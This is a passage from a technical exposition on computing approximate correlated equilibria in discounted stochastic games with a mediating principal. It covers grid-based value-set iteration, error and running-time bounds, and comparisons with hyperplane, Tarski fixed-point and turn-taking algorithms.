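To achieve an error of ε in the values and a slack of δ in the incentive constraints, they set

ξ = (1 − γ) · min(ε, δ/2)

With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, this gives ξ = 0.01. The published bound is about 1.06 million rounds per state for two agents and 1.1 trillion for five. Using 1/ξ + 3 instead gives 1.09 million and 1.2 trillion. Each additional agent multiplies the bound by about 100.

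These figures assume that each round removes a single grid point, but a typical round removes many. Gan and Mandal ran their version on a problem with four states and five actions, and it stopped after 37 rounds.

### What the algorithm guarantees

The final set V contains every inducible value. The starting box contains V*, and if some iterate W contains V*, then so does the next one, because

V* = Φ(V*) ⊆ Φ(W) ⊆ Φ̂(W)

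V may also contain values that no correlated equilibrium delivers. But a policy with slightly imperfect incentives delivers each of them approximately. Gan and Majumdar call a policy (ε, δ)-optimal if

- it violates no incentive constraint by more than δ, and
- it gives the principal at least the value of the best exact correlated equilibrium, minus ε.

The comparison favours the algorithm, since only its policy, not the benchmark, may use the slack. Any efficient algorithm needs some such allowance unless P = NP.

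To find an (ε, δ)-optimal policy, the principal picks the vector in V(s_init) whose entry for the principal is largest. That entry is at least as large as the principal's best entry in V*(s_init), because V contains V*. The proof must still show that the principal can deliver any target in V to within ε, with incentive violations of at most δ.

### Recovering a policy

Since V = Φ̂(V), the right inclusion gives V ⊆ N_ξ(Φ(V)). Every target in V is therefore within ξ of a value that the principal can split exactly. When the principal holds a target v in state s, it proceeds as follows:

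1. Find a value ṽ in Φ(V)(s) that differs from v by at most ξ in each entry.
2. Split ṽ into a distribution μ over recommendations and onward values w from V, and draw the recommendations from μ.
3. After the players take actions **c** and the state becomes s′, take w(**a**, **c**, s′) as the new target.

The new target lies in V(s′), so the principal can continue forever. The exact procedure skips the correction from v to ṽ. Without that correction, the targets could drift out of V, as they did in the example with g = 3.1.

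The corrections introduce errors, which Gan and Majumdar bound by imagining a subsidised game. At the start of each step, an outside sponsor pays each player the difference between their entries in v and ṽ. A payment may be negative, but its absolute value is at most ξ.

In the subsidised game, the policy delivers its targets exactly. The payment plus the value of the split is (v − ṽ) + ṽ = v, so the targets satisfy this game's Bellman equation. They are also bounded, so the earlier argument for bounded self-generating sets applies.

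The agents also have no reason to disobey. The sponsor fixes the current payment before the principal draws its recommendations, so an agent receives it whether or not it obeys. Disobeying can change only the current reward and the next target, and μ and w satisfy the incentive constraint for these. An agent therefore gains nothing by deviating in a single step and, by the one-shot deviation principle, nothing by deviating in more than one. This makes the policy an exact correlated equilibrium of the subsidised game. Gan and Majumdar reach the same conclusion through the truncated games described earlier.

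Now remove the sponsor. Whatever the agents do, this changes each player's total by at most

ξ + γξ + γ²ξ + … = ξ/(1 − γ)

This is at most ε by the choice of ξ, so the policy delivers its target to within ε. Removing the payments may also lower an agent's total from obeying by up to ξ/(1 − γ) and raise its total from disobeying by up to the same amount. An agent can therefore gain at most 2ξ/(1 − γ) ≤ δ by disobeying.

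The last bound is slightly loose. The payment in the current step is the same whether or not the agent obeys, so only later payments matter, and the gain is at most 2γξ/(1 − γ).

The policy also meets a stricter condition than the formal definition of slack requires. That definition multiplies an agent's gain by the probability of hearing the recommendation, so it would allow a gain of 100δ after a recommendation that the agent hears 1% of the time. Under this policy, no agent can gain more than δ after any recommendation.

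This proof does not depend on V having come from iterating on a large box, so any bounded fixed point of Φ̂ gives approximate equilibria. However, a smaller fixed point may omit the values the principal wants most.

If the principal ran out of time before the iteration stopped, it could measure how far the current sets extend beyond their exact update. By the same argument, it could then use the largest such distance in place of ξ in the error bounds.

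Gan and Mandal use the corrected splitting procedure for cost limits. A target is within ξ of a value that respects the threshold, so it can exceed the threshold by at most ξ. The actual cost can exceed the target by at most ξ/(1 − γ). With the same choice of ξ, the actual cost can therefore exceed the threshold by at most δ.

### Storing the targets

An exact target may need more and more digits as play continues. Gan and Majumdar prevent this by running the whole algorithm on a grid with half the spacing, ξ/2, and rounding each target to a grid point before correcting it.

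The grid point they choose must be close both to the target and to some value that the principal can split. Such a point always exists. The target v and some value ṽ in Φ(V)(s) differ by at most ξ/2 in each entry, so a cube with sides ξ/2 contains both. Every cube of that size contains a grid point, which is then within ξ/2 of both v and ṽ in each entry. Rounding and correction together move the target by at most ξ, and the error bounds stay the same.

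With a fixed rule for splitting, the policy needs only a finite memory. For two agents and ξ = 0.01, the finer grid has 203 values along each axis, which gives about 8.4 million possible targets. The principal can store any of them in 23 bits, however long the game has lasted.

Gan and Mandal leave the targets unrounded. They show that if a linear program computes each split and returns a corner solution, each step adds at most a fixed number of digits. The numbers still get longer, but slowly enough that the principal can efficiently compute its action after any given history.

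### The cooperation game on a grid

In the cooperation game, a grid spacing of ξ = 0.1 gives 51 starting values from −1 to 4. With γ = 2/3, this spacing corresponds to ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.6.

The game allows only pure recommendations, so its value sets are not convex. We leave out the convex hull in step 4 because it would add values between those of defection and cooperation that no pure recommendation supports. Each remaining grid value is within ξ of the exact update by construction, which is all we need to recover a policy. The inducible values 0 and 3 are on the grid, so rounding cannot remove them.

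From round 1 on, the set always contains −0.1, 0 and 0.1, which come from joint defection. The table shows the other grid values, which come from cooperation:

| Round | g = 2 | g = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 3.7 | 3.1 to 3.7 |
| 2 | 2.2 to 3.5 | 3.1 to 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 3.1 to 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 | 3.1 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 2.6 to 3.3 | 3.1 to 3.3 |
| 6 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 3.1 to 3.3 |
| 7 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 3.1 to 3.3 |

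For g = 2, the iteration reaches its final set, {−0.1, 0, 0.1} ∪ {2.7, 2.8, …, 3.3}, after six rounds, and the seventh leaves it unchanged. The six rounds remove 41 of the 51 grid values.

Suppose that the principal picks the highest target, 3.3. Splitting it exactly would require a promise of 3.45, which is not in the set, so the principal corrects the target to 3.2, which a promise of 3.3 supports. At the next step the target is again 3.3, so the principal recommends cooperation forever. The players get 3, which is 0.3 less than the target. This gap equals the error bound ξ/(1 − γ), so the bound cannot be improved in general. Similarly, the principal corrects the target 2.7 to 2.8 at every step and recommends cooperation forever, which gives the players 0.3 more than the target.

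For g = 3.1, the final set after four rounds still contains 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, although no exact equilibrium involves cooperation. With the target 3.3, the principal again recommends cooperation forever. Obeying is worth 3 and defecting is worth 3.1, so the policy violates the incentive constraint by 0.1, well within the allowed slack of 0.6. If the principal's payoff is the sum of the players' payoffs, the principal gets 6 when the players obey, compared with 0 in the best exact equilibrium.

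This final set is more than 3 away from V* = {0}, so the algorithm's output need not be close to V*. The algorithm guarantees that the set contains V* and that every other value in the set is close to the payoff of some approximate equilibrium.

A finer grid would remove cooperation from this game. Let w be the highest value in the final set. Some promise of at most w supports w to within ξ, so w ≤ 1 + 2w/3 + ξ, and hence w ≤ 3 + 3ξ. Cooperation requires a promise of at least 3.15, so the final set cannot support it if ξ is below 0.05. With ξ = 0.04, cooperation disappears in round 8, compared with round 6 in the exact iteration.

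More generally, if a player gains η by defecting rather than cooperating forever, the grid can retain cooperation only if η is at most 2ξ. For any given game, a fine enough grid brings the final sets as close to V* as desired, by the same compactness argument as for the exact iterates. But no single spacing works for every game, because η can be arbitrarily small.

### Earlier finite schemes

Murray and Gordon's exact algorithm was not guaranteed to stop. In 2009 Mac Dermed and Isbell attributed this to the jumps discussed earlier, in which a tiny change in the inputs removes a large part of the output. They also pointed out that the exact sets could need an unlimited number of corners.

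Their remedy is to enclose each set with a fixed collection of hyperplanes, which are lines for two players and planes for three. After each exact update, the algorithm moves every hyperplane inward, without turning it, until it touches the new set. The enclosed region becomes the next approximation, and because it always contains the exact update, the algorithm loses no equilibrium values.

Fixing the directions serves the same purpose as fixing the grid. It ensures that no hyperplane moves back outward. If the method chose new directions in every round, it could enlarge the set by as much as the update had just shrunk it, and might never stop.

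The algorithm stops when no set has shrunk by more than ε₁ in Hausdorff distance. Mac Dermed and Isbell claim that the number of rounds this takes is at most proportional to 1/ε₁. They also claim that the final sets contain all exact equilibrium values and that no player can gain more than ε₁/(1 − γ) by deviating from the resulting policy.

In 2011 MacDermed and colleagues made the method much faster with the QPACE algorithm. It stores only the position, or offset, of each hyperplane and updates each offset with one linear program. To combine the sets of several possible next states, it takes a weighted average of their offsets. This is exact for two players. With three or more it can introduce an error, so QPACE runs at twice the precision. It stops when every offset changes by less than ε/2, where ε is the chosen precision.

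Gan and Majumdar object that both papers lack the formal analysis needed to support their main claims. The objection is partly justified. Mac Dermed and Isbell's proof of correctness is one paragraph long. Once the sets have almost stopped shrinking, they give the players a small bonus in each state, equal to the amount by which that state's set shrank, and assert that the iteration would have converged exactly in the modified game.

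However, one bonus per state is not enough. In the grid run with g = 2, the target 3.3 needs a payment of 0.1 at every step, the target 2.7 needs a deduction of 0.1, and the target 0 needs neither, although all three belong to the same state. Gan and Majumdar's payments avoid this problem because they depend on the current target.

Their argument also largely repairs the earlier claim about errors. If the last exact update shrank no set by more than ε₁, every value in the final sets is within ε₁ of a value that the principal can split. The recovery procedure then works with ε₁ in place of ξ, and its values are off by at most ε₁/(1 − γ).

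The bound on a player's gain from deviating depends on how the algorithm computes the punishments. If it computes them exactly in advance, only the payoff from obeying can be inaccurate, and the player gains at most ε₁/(1 − γ), as Mac Dermed and Isbell claim. If it takes them from the approximate sets, the payoff from deviating can be inaccurate too, and the general bound is twice as large.

The claim about the number of rounds is weaker. A round may shrink one corner of one state's set and leave everything else unchanged, and Mac Dermed and Isbell acknowledge that progress need not be uniform. In QPACE, each round before the last must change at least one offset by ε/2 or more, so the algorithm must stop. But the resulting bound on the number of rounds is proportional to the number of states times the number of hyperplanes, divided by ε. Higher precision also requires more hyperplanes, so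 the bound grows faster than 1/ε.

MacDermed and colleagues take their convergence and error bounds from the 2009 paper, so any gap in the earlier proof affects QPACE too.

In experiments, both methods needed far less work than such bounds suggest. Mac Dermed and Isbell tested random games with rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9. For a game with 100 states, two players and two actions per player, with ε₁ = 0.02, they ran the algorithm with 6, 12, 36 and 120 hyperplanes, and 12 gave the shortest total running time. Their guarantee that the algorithm stops requires the hyperplanes to enlarge each set by less than ε₁. Using 12 hyperplanes can enlarge a set by 0.3, 15 times as much, but only the version with 6 sometimes failed to converge. The method remained practical up to about 15 joint actions, which limited it to four players.

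MacDermed and colleagues used random games with ten states, two players, two actions each, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 as their standard test. QPACE was about 240 times faster on these games than the 2009 method. Part of the gain came from starting each linear program at the previous round's solution, which was usually close to the new one. After the tenth round, this reduced the time per round from 1.5 seconds to 0.2. At very high precision the 2009 method could be faster, because it stores only the corners that a set has, while QPACE updates every hyperplane.

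The experiments in both papers use the harshest possible punishments, computed in advance, rather than punishments taken from the value sets themselves. The harshest punishments may not be credible. Gan and Majumdar's guarantee covers credible punishments, but they report no experiments.

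## What the computation costs

On a grid, value-set iteration repeatedly tests whether a grid point survives the next round. A computer can do each test efficiently by solving a linear program. The computation is demanding because the number of tests grows quickly with the number of players and the accuracy required.

### One round as a set of linear programs

To apply the rounded operator Φ̂, the algorithm checks, for each state s and grid point v, whether v lies within ξ of Φ(V)(s). It searches for a value ṽ within ξ of v, along with a distribution μ and onward values w that deliver ṽ. As formulated, this problem is not a linear program, because the Bellman equation multiplies the unknowns μ and w.

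Gan and Majumdar remove the products with a substitution that MacDermed and colleagues had already used. Each V(s′) is a convex polytope with corners g₁, …, g_L, so any onward value in it is a weighted average of the corners:

w(**a**, **c**, s′) = Σⱼ yⱼ(**a**, **c**, s′) · gⱼ

The weights yⱼ are nonnegative and sum to 1. Now replace each product μ(**a**) · yⱼ(**a**, **c**, s′) with a single new variable zⱼ(**a**, **c**, s′). These variables must satisfy

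zⱼ(**a**, **c**, s′) ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zⱼ(**a**, **c**, s′) = μ(**a**)

and the Bellman equation becomes

ṽ = Σ μ(**a**) · r(s, **a**) + γ · Σ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, **a**) · Σⱼ zⱼ(**a**, **a**, s′) · gⱼ

where the outer sums run over the joint actions **a**. The rewards, transition probabilities and corners are known numbers, so the equation is linear in the unknowns. The same substitution makes both sides of the incentive constraint linear.

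The new program has a solution exactly when the old one does. If μ(**a**) > 0, dividing z by μ(**a**) recovers the weights. If μ(**a**) = 0, every z for that recommendation is 0, and any promise works because the principal never recommends **a**.

In the cooperation game with γ = 2/3 and g = 2, let V be the segment from (0, 0) to (3, 3). The principal recommends joint cooperation with probability p and joint defection otherwise. After cooperation it promises 3y to each player, where y is the weight on the corner (3, 3). Each player's value is then p(1 + 2y), which contains the product py. With z = py, the value is p + 2z, and the conditions are

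p + 2z ≥ 2p and 0 ≤ z ≤ p

The principal can deliver a value of 1 by choosing p = 1/2 and z = 1/4. Then y = 1/2, so it promises 3/2 after cooperation, which is just enough.

The program needs z variables only for the cases where everyone obeys or one agent deviates. With two agents and a principal who have two actions each, there are 8 joint recommendations and 24 such cases. Each case needs one variable for each combination of corner and next state. The principal could shrink the program further by finding the worst vector for each agent in each V(s′) once per round. The punishments are then known numbers, and only the 8 cases where everyone obeys need z variables.

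For cost limits, Gan and Mandal use the same substitution but replace the incentive constraint with ṽ₂ ≤ θ(s). If an action could lead to a state whose value set is empty, their program sets the probability of that action to 0.

### The total running time

Let N be the number of grid points in the starting box. Each round tests up to N points in each of |S| states, and the iteration stops after at most about |S| · N rounds. The computation therefore solves at most about |S|² · N² linear programs. Gan and Majumdar state that the total time is polynomial in |S|, the number of joint actions and (1/ξ)^(n+1). Once the final sets are known, finding the recommendation after a given history requires solving one linear program for each past step and one for the current step.

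The exponent is n + 1 because a value vector has one entry for each agent and one for the principal, so the grid has n + 1 dimensions. If the principal's payoff is the sum of the agents' payoffs, the principal's entry is redundant and the exponent falls to n, although the errors in the agents' payoffs then add up in the principal's. Gan and Mandal's vectors contain only a reward and a cost, so their exponent is 2.

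The table shows N for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, with every player's total scaled to lie between −1/2 and 1/2:

| Discount factor γ | Grid spacing ξ | Two agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 12,167 | 148 million |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.09 million | 1.2 trillion |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 1.01 billion | 10¹⁸ |

Extra accuracy also takes much more computation than in an MDP. With γ = 0.9, ordinary value iteration needs about 22 more rounds for each additional decimal digit. In value-set iteration with two agents, an additional digit multiplies N by nearly 1,000 and the bound on the number of linear programs by nearly a million.

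Gan and Majumdar nevertheless call the algorithm polynomial for fixed ε, δ and γ if the input lists the rewards for every joint action, because that list also grows exponentially with n. If each player has two actions, the list has 2^(n+1) entries per state, and 100^(n+1) is roughly that number to the power 6.6, so the algorithm is polynomial in the input length but with a high degree.

### Searching for corners

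Most of the tests are unnecessary in practice, because a polytope is determined by its corners and most grid points lie in its interior. Gan and Mandal's Python implementation searches for the corners directly:

1. Find one value in the exact update Φ(V)(s), and start with the grid cell that contains it.
2. For each edge of the current polygon, find the grid point in the ξ-neighbourhood of Φ(V)(s) that lies farthest out in the direction of that edge.
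3. If the point lies beyond the edge, add it and recompute the polygon.
4. Stop when no edge has a point beyond it.

The result is correct because any grid point outside a polygon lies beyond at least one of its edges. Each search is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are the point's two grid coordinates.

Gan and Mandal use rewards and costs between −1 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 the totals lie between −10 and 10. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 has about 4 million points per state. If the final polygon has 20 corners, the search needs roughly 40 mixed-integer programs, because each one either finds a new corner or confirms an edge. The implementation can process the states in parallel, since each new set depends only on the sets from the previous iteration.

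All their experiments use the earlier problem with four states and five actions, which took 37 rounds with a cost limit of 2. They plot the shrinking sets, the sequence of targets during one run of the resulting policy, and the final sets for several lower cost limits. They report no running times and no comparison with other algorithms, so the experiments show that the method works on a small problem but not how it scales.

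With d kinds of cost, each value vector has d + 1 entries, so three kinds of cost would increase the number of grid points from 4 million to about 16 trillion. Searching for corners avoids listing these points, but polytopes in higher dimensions can have far more corners and faces. Gan and Mandal suggest combining the method with heuristics or reinforcement learning.

### Why the algorithm needs some slack

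All these algorithms return policies that may violate the constraints by up to δ. Gan and Majumdar justify this for games with an example. In it, the best exact equilibrium gives the principal 1/2, the highest possible value, but every equilibrium with rational probabilities gives the principal −1/2, the lowest.

The game has two agents and γ = 1/2. Agent 1 either joins or quits. If it joins, agent 2 faces the same choice. If both join, the principal takes a certain action with probability q, which makes joining worth q to agent 1 and −q to agent 2 when each decides. The principal gets 1/2 only if both join.

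An agent who quits enters a punishment game with the principal. In agent 1's version, both choose *a* or *b* at each step. The agent gets 1 if both choose *a* and 2 if both choose *b*, and play continues. If the choices differ, the agent gets nothing from then on. Let x be the probability that the principal chooses *a*. The agent's total is 2x/(2 − x) if it always chooses *a*, and 4(1 − x)/(1 + x) if it always chooses *b*. The first total rises with x and the second falls, so the principal holds the agent to the lowest value by making them equal. This happens at x = (7 − √33)/2, or about 0.628, where both totals are

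√(11/3) − 1 ≈ 0.915

The punishment starts one step after the agent quits, so quitting is worth at least half of this number, c ≈ 0.457, to agent 1. Agent 2's punishment game has the same payoffs with the signs reversed, so quitting is worth at least −c to agent 2. Agent 1 therefore joins only if q ≥ c, and agent 2 joins only if q ≤ c. Both join only if q is exactly c, which is irrational. (Gan and Majumdar give the required q as 0.915, without the last step of discounting, but the argument needs only that it is irrational.)

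Allowing a tiny slack removes the problem. If the principal uses q = 0.457 and x = 0.628, agent 1 would gain less than 0.001 by quitting, and agent 2 would gain nothing.

However, allowing slack helps only if the benchmark has none. For any δ below 1, Gan and Majumdar adjust the rewards so that the best policy with slack δ again gives the principal 1/2, while the best one with the same slack and rational probabilities gives −1/2. They therefore compare their algorithm's policy with the best *exact* equilibrium.

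The example rules out algorithms that write every probability as a ratio of integers, but not those that return expressions such as (7 − √33)/2. Exact algorithms of this second kind exist for two-player zero-sum games, but they take exponential time.

In their introduction, Gan and Majumdar also justify slack on the grounds that even a constant-factor approximation is NP-hard without it. The paper does not prove this for policies with memory, which are the kind value-set iteration computes. Its only NP-hardness theorem is about stationary policies, and that theorem holds even with slack. The earlier statement that any efficient algorithm needs slack unless P = NP is therefore unproved for policies with memory.

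### Games in which few players act at a time

If only a few players act in each state, the rewards and transitions depend only on those players' actions, so the input does not grow exponentially with n. For such games, Gan and Majumdar give a variant of the algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n. They restrict it to these games because finding the best correlated equilibrium can be intractable even in a one-shot game with a compact description.

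The variant ignores the values of agents who have not acted recently. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent last acted 57 steps ago. Changing its current value by 1, the whole range of possible totals, would have changed its total at that earlier time by only 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.0025. The principal can therefore ignore this agent's value without noticeably affecting the agent's incentives when it acted.

To know whose values matter, the algorithm must remember which states play has recently passed through. It treats the current state and the previous λ states together as one large state, where

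λ = log(ξ/4) / log γ

For γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.01, λ is about 57. The number of large states can then reach |S|⁵⁸, so a game with ten states could have 10⁵⁸ large states. The number is smaller if each state can lead to only a few others.

The grids also remain enormous. If the principal and one agent act in each state, the 58 recorded states can involve up to 58 agents, so the value sets need up to 59 dimensions. In a game with 58 agents or fewer, the original algorithm also needs at most 59 dimensions and does not have to record past states. With more agents, the variant has the better bound, but that bound still allows about 10¹³⁶ grid points for each large state. The published bound is even higher because it counts the principal separately in each of the 58 states.

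The result is therefore mainly theoretical. It shows that for a fixed discount factor and accuracy, the running time for these games need not be exponential in n. The algorithm keeps only 7 past states in memory when γ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.05, but 826 when γ = 0.99 and ξ = 0.001.

### Keeping one point per state

A principal who needs only some equilibrium, not the best one, might not need whole sets. Gan and Majumdar suggest keeping a single point per state. For example, one could follow the one-round existence proof in each round, promising the current point vₖ(s′) whatever the agents do and taking the resulting equilibrium payoffs as the next point. If the first point lies in the starting box, then vₖ lies in Vₖ for every k by monotonicity. This requires memory polynomial in n.

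Because the sets Vₖ are closed and nested, the distance from vₖ to V* shrinks to 0 and every limit point lies in V*. But the points may never enter V*, so Gan and Majumdar's conclusion that they eventually do does not follow. In the earlier example with one state, one action and a reward of 1, V* contains only 3, and points that start from 0 approach 3 without reaching it.

Even if vₖ is close to V*, it does not provide a policy either, because the promises that support it lead back to the arbitrary starting point after k steps. The same happens with the exact sets.

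If two successive points nearly coincide at every state, the principal can promise the same point forever, which gives it a policy and an approximate stationary equilibrium. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so the points cannot converge quickly in every game unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. In the two-state game of Zinkevich and colleagues, the points can cycle and never converge.

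A cycle is also enough, because if the points for all states come close to their values in an earlier round, the principal can forever repeat the promises made between the two rounds. But the points for all states together have about |S| · (n + 1) coordinates, so the obvious bound on the time until they come close to earlier values is exponential in both |S| and n. Gan and Majumdar leave open whether any algorithm can find one correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in n. The known hardness results don't settle this question because they concern stationary equilibria.

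### General algorithms for Tarski fixed points

Φ̂ is a monotone map on a finite lattice, so general algorithms for finding Tarski fixed points apply to it in principle. Researchers measure these algorithms by how many times they must evaluate a monotone map on a grid with k coordinates, each with m possible values. Applying the map repeatedly from the top of the grid takes at most about km evaluations, because every round before the last lowers at least one coordinate.

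Binary search can be much faster. With one coordinate, the algorithm evaluates the map at the middle value. Monotonicity guarantees a fixed point in the lower half if the result is lower than that value, and in the upper half if it is higher. Searching each coordinate this way takes on the order of (log m)^k evaluations.

Researchers have recently improved this bound a great deal. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *The Mystery Deepens*, found an algorithm for four coordinates that needs on the order of (log m)² evaluations, which is the best possible. Later that year, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, gave an algorithm for any k ≥ 3 that needs at most on the order of

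5^k · (log₂ m)^⌈log₂ k⌉

evaluations. They also proved that the exponent of log m must grow in proportion to log k. No algorithm, even a randomised one, can therefore manage with a number of evaluations that is polynomial in both k and log m.

For 8 coordinates with 2¹⁰⁰ values each, and ignoring constant factors, binary search takes 10¹⁶ evaluations and the new algorithm takes about 4 · 10¹¹. Repeated application could take 10³¹. These figures leave out the work between evaluations, which the theory does not bound.

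Value-set iteration, by contrast, has many coordinates and few values for each. Suppose a game has 100 states, and an algorithm describes each state's value set with 12 hyperplanes, as Mac Dermed and Isbell did, and allows 100 positions for each hyperplane. With these 1,200 coordinates, repeated application takes at most about 120,000 rounds, while the factor 5^k alone is 5¹²⁰⁰.

The faster algorithms also find a fixed point that may not be the greatest one. In the cooperation game, if the highest value in V is x, the highest value in Φ(V) is 1 + 2x/3 when x is at least 3/2, and 0 otherwise. Binary search on the range from −6 to 6 first tries x = 0, finds that 0 maps to itself, and stops with the set {0}, missing cooperation.

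Etessami and colleagues proved that finding the greatest fixed point is NP-hard even with one coordinate. For a formula with n variables, each number from 1 to 2^n can stand for one assignment of true and false. One monotone map sends 0 to itself, leaves any other number unchanged if its assignment satisfies the formula, and lowers it by 1 otherwise. Its greatest fixed point is 0 exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Their proof uses the mirror image of this map and the least fixed point. An algorithm that can only evaluate the map may have to try every number.

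This shows that a much faster algorithm for finding the greatest fixed point would have to use some property of the game besides monotonicity. It does not make value-set iteration itself NP-hard, because the hard example has exponentially many values, while a grid for a fixed number of agents has only polynomially many points.

In two-player zero-sum games, the map is also a contraction, so it has only one fixed point, and any algorithm that finds a fixed point finds the right one. Each state needs only one coordinate. Etessami and colleagues showed that approximating the values of Shapley's games reduces to finding a Tarski fixed point. According to Gan and Majumdar, this approach gives the best known time bound when the discount factor may be extremely close to 1. Chen, Li and Yannakakis report that, for maps that are both monotone and contractions, a 2025 algorithm by Batziou and colleagues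 needs on the order of (log(1/ε))^⌈k/3⌉ evaluations, with polynomial work in each step.

### Algorithms for narrower classes of games

Economists have mostly studied pure-strategy subgame perfect equilibria with public lotteries, where each round takes less computation. Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin developed a method for repeated games that Yeltekin, Cai and Judd later extended to games with states. The method fixes a list of directions and finds how far the updated set extends in each one, which takes one small linear program for each direction and joint action. With 64 directions and four joint actions, a round needs 256 programs per state, compared with about a million tests on the grid for two agents and a principal.

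Part of the saving comes from the simpler equilibrium concept. Since everyone knows the recommended joint action, the program has no probability variables, and the products that required the substitution never arise. The method also gives no error bound in advance, and more directions are needed if the gap between its inner and outer approximations is too wide. The number of directions needed for a given accuracy still grows exponentially with the number of players.

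A more recent algorithm for this class of equilibria needs fewer rounds because it combines value iteration with policy iteration, which fixes a policy and solves for its value exactly. In the cooperation game with g = 2, the incentive constraint is slack under permanent cooperation, since cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 2. The algorithm can therefore solve v = 1 + (2/3)v to get 3 in one step, whereas value-set iteration only approaches 3. When a constraint binds, a small change in the promised values can change what the players are willing to do, so the algorithm uses value iteration instead. In early simulations, the combined algorithm was much faster than previous methods.

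The theory behind this algorithm gives an upper bound on its running time for two players. With three or more players, the equilibrium value set can have infinitely many extreme points, in which case an algorithm that stores these points has to approximate the set.

The fastest known method for private recommendations applies to two-player games in which the players take turns and play ends after a fixed last step. In *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2024) compute a nearly optimal correlated equilibrium of such a game in time polynomial in the game's size and log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error. Each additional digit of accuracy therefore adds a moderate amount of work, whereas with a grid it multiplies the work.

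Zhang and colleagues' algorithm works with the Pareto frontier of each state and action, the curve that shows the most one player can get for each amount the other gets. Earlier algorithms stored every corner of these curves, and the number of corners can grow exponentially. This algorithm calculates only the points it needs. To find a point on one curve, it works out which points it needs on the curves for the next states, and it saves the results so it doesn't have to recalculate them.

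The size of a game here means the number of its states and actions, not the number of its histories. In one of the paper's examples, two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile. With 50 matches, the game has about 100 states but more than 20 billion possible courses of play. Many earlier algorithms for optimal correlated equilibria take time polynomial in the size of the full game tree, so they are of little use for games like this one.

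The method requires the game to have a last step, because its calculations run forward through the states until the game ends. In an infinite game they would never finish, and cutting the game short can eliminate the equilibria of interest, as it does in the cooperation game. Zhang and colleagues also impose incentive constraints only along the recommended path of play, so they allow threats that are not credible, like the one in Solan's example.
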